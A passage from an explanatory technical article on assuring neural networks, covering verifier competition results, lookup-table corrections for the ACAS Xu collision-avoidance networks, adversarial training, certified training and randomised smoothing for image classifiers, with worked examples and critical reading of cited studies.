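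These properties range from a change to one pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Ladner and colleagues do not list how many pixels each property alters or how large the changes may be, but the three that were slow to check probably alter the most. A small change in one pixel leaves most ReLUs in the same state, so few need splitting. The result therefore establishes that a proof is feasible for a network of this size when the set of inputs is small enough, but not that VGG-16 is robust in general.

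Vision transformers were much harder to verify, although the ones tested were tiny. A transformer combines information from different parts of its input through a mechanism called attention, which involves more complicated functions than ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team, which supplied these networks, cut them to two or three layers with three attention heads each and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Each property allowed every pixel value to change by up to 1/255, and α,β-CROWN still failed to decide 77 of the 200 properties within 100 seconds each.

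Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 in roughly a second each. That could be a real advance, but these results cannot confirm it, because the designers of this set of questions had removed almost all the cases with counterexamples. A faulty tool that always answered "proved" would have scored nearly full marks. ACT also lost points for ten answers elsewhere in the competition, three of them on ACAS Xu.

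The sentence classifiers are the entries in the table most similar to language models, but the similarity is limited. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input, so the proofs do not cover the language model.

Some questions about ordinary image classifiers also remain difficult to answer. α,β-CROWN answered 38 of 60 questions in a set where the networks had been trained in ways meant to make them easier to verify, but many of the questions were chosen to be hard. For larger networks, some tools can fall back on probabilistic guarantees, but those allow exceptions.

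### What a proof leaves open

The usefulness of a proof depends on the property it proves. One of the 2017 properties required that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex refuted it for 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was later judged acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The property was too strict, but this did little harm because a failed proof leads people to examine the counterexample. A property that is too weak is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and gives people no reason to re-examine the property.

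The ten properties also cover only selected situations. A network could satisfy all of them and still disagree with the table somewhere else.

The next gap is between the network in the proof and the software that runs it. Many proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but software rounds the result of each operation, so even the order of additions can matter. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. An output on the safe side of a limit in exact arithmetic may therefore fall on the unsafe side when the aircraft's software computes it. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, for speed. It regularly checked the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct answers.

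The problem remained in the 2026 competition, where the organisers ran every reported counterexample through one fixed version of the same software. If the output broke the property only when they allowed a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool got its points, but the counterexample did not overrule another tool's proof. Two tools could therefore give opposite answers to the same question and both get full marks. Engineers can guard against rounding errors by proving a property with some margin, but they then need a reliable limit on those errors in the software that will fly. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, say that its bounds account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

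Verifiers can also contain bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools lost points for at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one such answer. Most of these penalties went to one new tool for faulty counterexample files, which are harmless for safety, but a false proof would be much worse. The organisers now include questions with known answers or hidden counterexamples to catch wrong answers. In the longer term, they want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, so that engineers need not trust the verifier. This would be especially valuable for a tool like Vibecheck, whose code an AI system wrote.

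Finally, each property covers a single advisory, but whether the aircraft collide depends on a sequence of them. It also depends on how the drone carries out the turns, whether its sensors are right, and whether the intruder turns too. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer proved avoidance properties for aircraft and network together, but on simplified systems. Such a proof also depends on assumptions about how both aircraft move, which need separate evidence.

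### A lookup table for the network's mistakes

Unlike most uses of neural networks, ACAS Xu has an original table that gives the desired output for every situation it lists, so engineers can find and correct all the network's mistakes on that list. Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed combining the network with such corrections in 2021 under the name Safety Net, and Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, have since studied the approach in more detail.

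They first train a network on the entire table. Memorising the data, normally a fault in machine learning, is the aim here because the table contains every case that matters. They then run the network on every entry and store the correct advisory wherever the network's output is wrong. In flight, the system rounds its measurements to the nearest entry and uses the stored advisory if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the network's output.

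The combination thus agrees with the table at every entry, however badly the network has learned, although a worse network needs a bigger store. This is a strong guarantee for a system trained without constraints. It does not require a verifier such as Reluplex, because the number of entries is finite and a computer can check them all.

Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified, openly available systems, HCAS for horizontal turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. For comparison, the last row of the table below is a simple calculation of the memory that a plain list of the correct advisories would need at one byte per entry.

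| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of advisories | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Both Safety Nets would fit in a current flight computer. On a workstation they produced an advisory in under a tenth of a millisecond, and the system needs only one per second. Christensen and colleagues compare their sizes with the at least 4 GiB needed for a purely table-based ACAS X. This comparison overstates the saving, because the HCAS and VCAS tables are much smaller. A plain list would take less memory than either Safety Net, as the last row shows, and would be correct at every entry without a network.

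Christensen and colleagues estimate that packing the stored corrections far more tightly would bring VCAS down to about 20 MiB. But the case for the method depends on full-sized systems, and HCAS is simplified. For example, it fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, whereas the standards cover speeds up to 600 knots. They estimate that each part of a full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion entries. A plain list of that length would not fit in 512 MB, so compression would be useful, but they have not built a Safety Net of that size and expect it to be considerably larger than the ones for HCAS and VCAS.

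The guarantee also doesn't cover whether rounding to the nearest entry is safe. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's direction, which are 9° apart on average. The original system interpolates between neighbouring entries, so its advice there may differ from the Safety Net's. Damour and colleagues had avoided this by dividing the input space into 304,000 boxes and using verifiers, including Reluplex, to try to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout each box. Boxes without a proof went into the store. Their guarantee covered the points between entries, but only for one pair of speeds and the moment when the aircraft had no vertical separation left.

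Either version can be no better than the table it copies, because it copies the table's mistakes too. The method also needs a complete table, which doesn't exist for most uses of neural networks. For example, nobody can list the correct answer for every image a camera might take, and even with such a list, there would be too many images to check.

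## Image classifiers trained on deliberately altered inputs

An image classifier has no lookup table to correct its mistakes, and an attacker can search for images that it misclassifies. Adversarial training, a form of modified training, prepares the network for such images. At every training step, a program alters the images to mislead the network, which then learns from the altered versions.

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. It has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a network takes 3,072 inputs. The best ordinary networks classify 99.5% of the test images correctly.

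### Why tiny changes matter

The usual perturbation radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the L∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8.

Suppose that a classifier computes its score for "cat" by multiplying each of the 3,072 inputs by a weight and adding the results, and that the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.01. An attacker who wants a higher score raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. Each change adds only about 0.0003 to the score, but all of them push it the same way:

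3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

A deliberate change to the image can alter the classifier's answer whenever "cat" trails the leading class by less than the change adds to the "cat" score. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01, they typically move the score by about 0.017, which is 55 times less than the deliberate change does. A classifier that copes well with random noise can therefore still fail against an attacker.

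A deep ReLU network behaves like a linear one as long as no ReLU switches between active and inactive, so for small changes the attacker can use the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient gives how fast the loss rises as each input increases.

### Training against an attacker

Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form in 2018. Let ℓ be the loss on one image x with correct label y, and let δ be the change that the attacker makes. Training then looks for parameters that solve

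min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner part finds the most damaging change to each image, and the outer part adjusts the network to lower the average loss, E, on the damaged images. Solving the inner part exactly is as hard as formal verification, so Madry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use this version:

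1. Start from a random change within the radius of 8/255.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input.
3. Move every input by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Cut any total change larger than 8/255 back to 8/255.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds, then train on the result.

For example, if an input starts with a change of +3/255 and its gradient stays positive, the change grows to +5/255, then +7/255, and stops at +8/255. With the ten rounds, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

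Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, applied Madry's method to ResNet-18, a common image network of moderate size. The trained network reached 84.22% clean accuracy and 49.43% robust accuracy.

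### Why many defences failed

Robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the radius or because the attack is too weak to find one. Many defences looked robust because the attacks used to test them were too weak.

A defence might round every colour value to one of a few levels before passing the image to the network. Most tiny changes to a pixel then leave its rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by trying changes and watching the scores, or by replacing the rounding with a smooth function and using that function's gradient.

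Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner described this problem in 2018 as "obfuscated gradients" and got around defences that depended on it. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke many newer defences that their designers had already tested with purpose-built attacks. Simple bugs can have the same effect. In 2024, Carlini broke a defence called Sabre after fixing one line of its code.

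Researchers set up RobustBench in 2020 in response to earlier failures of this kind. This public leaderboard tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The set includes improved versions of PGD and an attack that uses only the network's outputs, so hiding the gradient does not stop that attack. The organisers restrict which kinds of defence may enter and lower a network's score if somebody finds a better attack on it. Adversarial training has held up comparatively well, but its scores are only upper limits on robustness, since a stronger attack could reduce them.

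### What the best networks achieve

According to Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), the most robust CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard in July 2026 had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Sajjad Amini and colleagues produced it in 2024 with a technique they apply after training, and the leaderboard had no newer entries.

Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 93.68% and 73.71% with a network of the same design. They trained it on 500 million images, a mix of the original photographs and 300 million distinct synthetic images from an image generator. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, although researchers regard the task as a toy problem.

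They also trained hundreds of smaller networks to predict what more data and computing power would achieve. They estimate that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024. A forecast that far beyond the data is very uncertain, and a better training method could make it obsolete. But it suggests that scaling up the existing method is not a realistic solution.

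Some of the remaining errors may occur because the attack made the object unrecognisable. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people and GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked images that their network got wrong. They judged that 727 no longer recognisably showed the object in the label, and excluding these raises the network's score to 79.49%. If people would classify all the other test images correctly, they would average 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. However, the three people all belonged to the research team, and a larger group might judge the images differently.

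Even on the corrected figure, an attacker defeats the network on about one image in five. That rate is far too high for a safety function that has to withstand attacks, though it may be acceptable for sorting photographs.

An average can also hide very weak cases. Jung and Szyller gave 1% of the training images wrong labels, choosing images that seemed easy to attack. After adversarial training, the network had learned 67.4% of these labels. A change within 8/255 restored the original answer in 91.1% of those cases, whereas an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of normal images. This comparison exaggerates the danger, because a planted label contradicts everything else the network has learned and should be easy to overturn. But the test did reveal a difference between training methods. Two other methods gave the network similar robust accuracy, but the original answer was restored in 88.59%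 of cases with one and 64.29% with the other.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do. Papers on robustness rarely show how many more, because they compare robust networks with one another. Bunzel compared all 186 robust networks on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust network in each category. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes.

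| Images | Radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (L∞) | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 (L₂) | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 (L∞) | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 (L∞) | 78.8% | 62.12% | 91% |

These gaps of 4 to 21 percentage points overstate how much accuracy networks lose when they are made robust, because the best ordinary networks often have better designs. Where Bunzel found an ordinary network of exactly the same design, the average gap in the L∞ categories was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. This comparison is still imperfect because the figures for ordinary networks come from other publications, which used their own training methods.

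Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off is inherent. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that it is, on the basis of a theoretical analysis. An example with invented numbers shows how such a trade-off can arise. Imagine images that belong to class +1 or class −1, and a classifier with two sources of information:

- One strong feature equals the correct class in 90% of images, and small changes cannot reverse it.
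- Each of 10,000 weak features equals 0.03 times the correct class, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

A single weak feature is almost useless, but the noise largely cancels when the classifier averages all 10,000. The average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 moves that average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time with or without an attack. No amount of training data removes this trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because the weak features are both informative and easy to change.

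The example proves that the trade-off is unavoidable for some data, but it does not prove this for photographs. Tianyu Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that a better definition of robustness could reconcile the two goals. The unrecognisable images that Bartoldson and colleagues found support part of that argument, because a network cannot reasonably be expected to call an image a horse after it has been altered to look like a deer.

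The gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard networks has also narrowed. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust networks rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. In experiments by Bartoldson and colleagues, more computing power raised both clean and robust accuracy. At least some of the loss in clean accuracy therefore comes from the limits of current training, but engineers who choose a robust network today still have to accept the whole loss.

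Developers can choose how much accuracy on unaltered images to give up for robustness. A widely used loss called TRADES adds a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the original and the altered image, and the weight of the penalty determines the balance. That choice needs its own justification in a safety case, because if attacks are unlikely, a robust network that misses more pedestrians in normal traffic could be more dangerous than a less robust one.

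### Gradients that people can read

Adversarial training may also make a network somewhat more transparent. One way to see which parts of an image affect a network's output is to draw its gradient as a picture. For an ordinary network, the picture usually looks like noise. Tsipras and colleagues reported that the gradients of adversarially trained networks match features that people recognise, such as the outlines of objects.

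The experiment with human viewers provides indirect support. PGD follows the gradient, so an attacked image shows what the gradient points towards. For 39% of the 727 unrecognisable images, most viewers made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced what looked like an object of the wrong class. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which Guy Gaziv and colleagues found that adversarial images fool people more easily if the attacked network was trained robustly. Both results suggest that robust networks depend more on features that people also use.

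Readable gradients are a modest gain for assurance. Each shows how the network responds to small changes in a single image, but does not link any weight to a requirement. A gradient picture that looks sensible to an engineer may also omit the cause of the network's next error.

### Training networks to be provable

Adversarial training provides no proof, and verifiers often fail to supply one afterwards. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain the difference between adversarial and certified training with two bounds on the worst loss that any allowed change could cause:

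ℓ(attack) ≤ ℓ(worst case) ≤ ℓ(bound)

Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the attack it uses may miss a more damaging change to the image. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound on that loss, and if the bound for an image is low enough, no allowed change to that image can alter the classifier's answer.

The simplest way to compute an upper bound is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes intervals through the network, as verifiers do. Suppose that, for a photograph of a cat, IBP gives a range of 2 to 5 for the "cat" score and 1 to 4 for the "dog" score. The proof fails because "dog" might reach 4 while "cat" is only 2. Training then calculates the loss from those two scores, even if no single image could produce both. To lower this loss, the network has to separate the two ranges or make them narrower. A network with narrower ranges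 reacts less to its inputs, which is one reason certified training tends to reduce accuracy so much.

Researchers have developed several versions:

- IBP (2019) minimises κ·ℓ(clean) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(bound). Training usually starts with a radius of zero and increases it gradually.
- CROWN-IBP (2020) calculates the final range with the more precise linear bounds that verifiers use, and can switch to plain intervals as training goes on.
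- SABR (2023) uses PGD to find a damaging change, then applies intervals only to a small box of images around it.
- MTL-IBP (2024) minimises α·ℓ(bound) + (1 − α)·ℓ(attack).

Networks trained only on precise bounds usually do worse than networks trained on crude intervals. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations. The loss from precise bounds can jump abruptly, which makes it hard to minimise. Also, a network trained on intervals adapts to them, so the intervals become more precise.

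SABR and MTL-IBP do not train on a true upper bound on the loss, because SABR's small box leaves out most of the allowed images and MTL-IBP mixes in a lower bound. A low training loss therefore does not prove that the network is robust. Engineers can get that guarantee only by running a verifier, such as α,β-CROWN, on the finished network.

### How much certified training has improved

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no alteration within the radius changes the classification. Researchers can usually raise it by accepting lower clean accuracy, so comparing one result per method can be misleading. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) instead compared the methods over a range of trade-offs between the two.

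All the experiments used the same seven-layer network design. For each method and set of images, an optimisation program tried 300 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, the training radius and the weights κ and α. It searched for the Pareto front, the set of results where neither clean nor certified accuracy can rise unless the other falls. α,β-CROWN then had up to 1,000 seconds per image to find a proof. The table gives two results for each method, with clean accuracy before certified accuracy. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes.

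| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 2/255 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, radius 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 71.40 / 55.54 and 69.18 / 55.99 | 52.59 / 35.09 and 50.98 / 35.35 | 34.24 / 20.79 and 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.78 / 59.86 and 76.33 / 60.94 | 55.11 / 33.77 and 52.47 / 34.41 | 32.38 / 20.71 and 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 81.96 / 64.11 and 80.15 / 64.44 | 56.06 / 34.26 and 54.93 / 34.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 and 40.61 / 28.86 |
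| MTL-IBP | 79.95 / 63.99 and 79.87 / 64.54 | 55.29 / 34.49 and 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.80 / 30.45 and 39.75 / 30.67 |

At the small radii, the newer methods are clearly better. At 8/255, IBP, the oldest method, has the highest certified accuracy in the table. MTL-IBP is within 0.1 points of that and has a clean accuracy about 3 points higher, which is a small gain for several years of work. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

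Some of the progress reported earlier also came from uneven tuning. The original CROWN-IBP paper reported 71.52% clean and 53.97% certified accuracy at 2/255. Better settings raised these to 76.78% and 59.86% without changing the basic idea.

The results in the table are too optimistic. Like most researchers in this field, Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings by their results on the test images, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. To measure the effect, they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings. On the test images, the new fronts were worse in every case at 2/255 and in almost every case at 8/255. The smaller training set may account for some of the drop, but Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well these networks handle new images. A safety case should therefore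 not treat such a score as independent test evidence, even though each proof remains valid.

At a perturbation radius of 8/255, the best certified accuracy is about 35%, compared with a robust accuracy of 75% for the best adversarially trained network. The two figures measure different things, and the networks differ greatly in size and training data. Jung and Szyller provide a closer comparison because they used the same ResNet-18 design for both training methods. Adversarial training gave 84.22% clean and 49.43% robust accuracy, while CROWN-IBP gave 35.94% and 25.82%. Their CROWN-IBP network was probably poorly tuned, since Kaulen and colleagues reached a clean accuracy of 55% with a different design. Even so, training for provable robustness at this radius clearly causes a large loss of accuracy.

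### A contrary result

In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) found that the training method that made networks easier to verify differed between datasets. On MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits with 784 inputs per image, 78% of images were verified at a radius of 0.08 with interval bound propagation (IBP) training, compared with 65% with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.006, the figures were only 1% with IBP and 67% with adversarial training. They concluded that IBP fails on complex images, possibly because these have more inputs.

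This experiment is too weak to show that engineers can generally skip certified training for photographs and verify adversarially trained networks instead. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was trained to resist changes of 8/255 and the IBP network only 2/255, so the training radius may explain part of the difference. Both networks were also small and had an unusual design meant for reasoning puzzles. The sample of 512 images is less of a problem, because its margin of error is about 4 points and the difference is 66 points.

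Some of the figures are also hard to believe. On MNIST, the share of images verified for the IBP network rises from 18% at a radius of 0.01 to 78% at 0.08. The share should not rise for a single network, because an image classified robustly at one radius is also classified robustly at any smaller radius. On CIFAR-10, 94% of images are verified for the adversarially trained network at a radius of 0.001. If that is a share of all test images, the network's clean accuracy must be at least 94%, slightly above that of the most robust network on the leaderboard. A network with about 191,000 parameters is very unlikely to achieve this, so the percentage probably counts something else. Deshmukh and colleagues do not report clean accuracy, which would have settled this.

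The choice of verifier may have contributed too, since Deshmukh and colleagues trained with intervals but verified with linear bounds. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, warn that a network trained against one kind of bound can score lower when a verifier uses another. In one of their MNIST examples, the more powerful of two verifiers certified 22% of the images, but at least one of the two certified 36%.

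The explanation based on the number of inputs also conflicts with the results of Kaulen and colleagues. Their IBP networks reached a certified accuracy of about 56% on CIFAR-10 at nearly the same radius, and over 20% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 12,288 inputs per image. The failure in *Veriphi* therefore more likely comes from how that network was built and trained than from a general limit of IBP.

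### How close certified training comes to constrained learning

Certified training resembles constrained learning in its aim, because it penalises a network for behaviour that nobody can prove safe, even if no attack has succeeded. When κ is zero, the IBP loss consists entirely of this penalty. However, Kurd and Kelly's engine controller rejected any adjustment that broke a limit, whereas certified training only raises the loss for a violation, and better results on other images can outweigh that increase.

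Even the best CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison cannot be certified at 2/255 on more than a third of the test images, including the roughly 20% of all test images that they misclassify without any attack. The methods have moved further from constrained learning over time. SABR and MTL-IBP relax the requirement for a proof during training, and at small radii their networks can be certified on more images than those trained with IBP.

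Each certificate covers only one image and its neighbourhood, so a new photograph needs its own. If there is time, a verifier may be able to prove that small changes to the new photograph would not alter the network's answer, but without a label it cannot prove that the answer is right. Retraining the network invalidates all the certificates. A network with a built-in limit on its sensitivity keeps that limit whatever it learns, but it can be wrong about a new photograph just as easily.

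## A robustness guarantee added to a finished image classifier

Certified training makes networks easier to verify but much less accurate. Randomised smoothing avoids this because it does not analyse the network. It runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent answer. The vote also determines how far an attacker could alter the image without changing that answer. Because the classifier can have any size or design, researchers could use the method on ImageNet photographs, with 150,528 inputs each, when no other certification method worked at that scale.

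### From a vote to a radius

Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues first used smoothing to certify an ImageNet classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the largest radius that the vote can support. Let f be the original classifier and δ random noise, drawn separately for every input from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier is

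g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + δ) = c) is highest

Suppose that f gives class A to the noisy copies with a probability of at least p, and that p is above ½. Then g returns A for every altered image x′ with

‖x′ − x‖₂ < R, where R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. For comparison, an L₂ radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

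The proof works by finding the worst possible f. In the example, f gives a wrong answer to at most 1% of the noisy copies. Altering the image moves the whole cloud of copies, and the attacker wants as many as possible to land where f is wrong. This is easiest if a flat boundary, at right angles to the direction of the change, separates the wrong answers from the right ones. The boundary is then 2.326 standard deviations from the original image, and a change of size d leaves class A with a share of

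Φ(2.326 − d/σ)

A change of 0.5 reduces the share from 99% to 91%, and a change of 1.0 reduces it to 63%. At 1.16 the vote is tied. No other classifier with the same vote can do worse, so the guarantee needs no assumptions about the network. The radius cannot be larger, because a classifier with that flat boundary would change its answer just beyond this distance. To certify a larger radius, engineers would have to know something about f besides the vote.

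### Sampling and abstaining

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent answer as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many get that answer.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p by a method that gives too high a value at most once in 1,000 times.
4. If the bound is above ½, return the answer and its radius. Otherwise, abstain.

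Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. The bound is then the value of p for which pⁿ = 0.001, the same calculation as for a test without failures. With n = 100,000 copies, the bound is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. Large radii therefore need strong noise, but strong noise also hides the object in the picture.

An ordinary network usually fails on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues modified the training by including noisy images. On ImageNet, their best certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at 3.0. The networks that achieved these results had clean accuracies of 67% and 44%, respectively.

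### A denoiser in front of the classifier

In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues kept an existing classifier and placed a denoiser in front of it, so that the classifier received nearly normal images. The theorem still applies, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f. However, they had to train the denoiser themselves, and certified accuracy at 0.5 was only 33%.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a publicly available diffusion model instead. Diffusion models are already trained to remove noise, which is how they generate images. They combined one with a classifier that had 88.6% clean accuracy and retrained neither. Certified accuracy at 0.5 rose to 71.1%. Image generation takes many passes, but they ran the denoiser only once per copy because repeated passes tended to add details that were not in the original.

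The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, for this method and the others in this section.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noisy images (2019) | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 |
| Existing denoiser and classifier (2022) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| One network trained to replace both (January 2025) | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |
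| Classifier trained on the denoiser's worst errors (September 2025) | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 |
| Noise level chosen for each image (December 2025) | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

All rows except the last make the method look better than it is, because they combine results from different noise levels, and engineers who deploy such a system have to choose one. With σ at 0.25, the system built by Carlini and colleagues has 82.8% clean accuracy and certifies 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, but none at 1.0. With σ at 1.0, it certifies 29.5% of images at a radius of 2.0, but clean accuracy drops to 60% and certified accuracy at 0.5 drops to 50%.

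The highest figures in the table come from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They start from the denoiser's mistakes. If e is the true noise in units of σ and ê is the denoiser's estimate, the classifier receives

x + σ(e − ê)

Any error in the estimate is therefore multiplied by σ. Hedayatnia and colleagues searched for noise that made the denoised image especially misleading and trained the classifier on the results, which gives up the advantage of leaving the classifier unchanged. They also tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the margin of error is about 9 points. Their lead over Carlini and colleagues could easily be chance at 0.5 but is too large for that at 1.5.

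Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, tried to avoid choosing a single noise level by having another network choose one for each image. The theorem assumes that the noise level stays the same when an attacker alters the image, so they smooth this network too and certify its choice with a separate vote. They checked their proofs in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics. In their own tests on ImageNet, the 2022 method with σ fixed at 0.5 beat the adaptive system at the first three radii, reaching 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%. The adaptive system did better only at 2.0, where the fixed one could certify nothing.

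### What the guarantee costs

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which decides by vote. The original classifier is as easy to attack as before, so engineers who certify the smoothed version but deploy the original to save time have no guarantee.

Voting is slow, and Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2022 method took 3 minutes 52 seconds on newer hardware, even with only 10,000 copies. Lei and colleagues trained a single network to both denoise and classify, which cut this to six seconds for a smaller version of the network in the table. A camera that takes ten pictures a second would still need 60 such processors to certify every picture. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports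 a speed-up of nearly ten times over standard smoothing, achieved by calculating the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network.

The system needs far fewer copies if it only has to give an answer, without a radius. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds per image but abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make the system abstain much more often, because a change just inside the radius may bring the vote close to a tie. Engineers therefore need a safe response for when the system gives no answer.

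Each certificate may also be wrong, with a probability of up to 0.1% at the usual settings. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method with deterministic guarantees, argues that this makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses and that reducing the risk would take many more copies. The claim about copies seems overstated. When the vote is unanimous, reducing the risk from one in a thousand to one in a billion only triples the number of copies needed for a given radius, because that number is proportional to the logarithm of the permitted risk. The certified answer may itself be wrong, which is a much larger problem and also affects other robustness certificates.

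### Changes outside the radius

An L₂ radius gives little protection against an attacker who can change every pixel slightly. Changing each of d inputs by ε produces an L₂ change of ε√d, so a radius of R covers only ε = R/√d. For an ImageNet photograph, √d is about 388, so the radius of 1.16 from the example covers a change of 0.003 per input, less than one of the 255 brightness steps. The usual test for adversarially trained ImageNet networks allows four steps, which would require a radius of 6.1.

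Smoothing does better on small images. On CIFAR-10, a maximum change of 2/255 corresponds to an L₂ radius of 0.43. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of the test images at a radius of 0.5 after some retraining of the classifier, with 91.2% clean accuracy. That slightly exceeds the best certified accuracy that Kaulen and colleagues found for certified training at 2/255, about 64.5%, and clean accuracy is 11 points higher. Smoothing had an advantage in this comparison because its classifier was larger and had learned from many more images. At 8/255, the required radius is 1.74, and certified training does better. Sun and colleagues certified only 8.8% of images with smoothing at a radius of 1.75, compared with about 35% for certified training at 8/255.

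Ordinary real-world changes are often much larger than any certified radius. Brightening every input of an ImageNet photograph by 1% of the full range is an L₂ change of 3.9, yet a person would hardly notice it. Fog or a slight rotation can change the inputs far more. Some researchers have adapted smoothing to handle such changes by randomising the change itself, such as the angle of rotation, but engineers must then list the relevant changes in advance.

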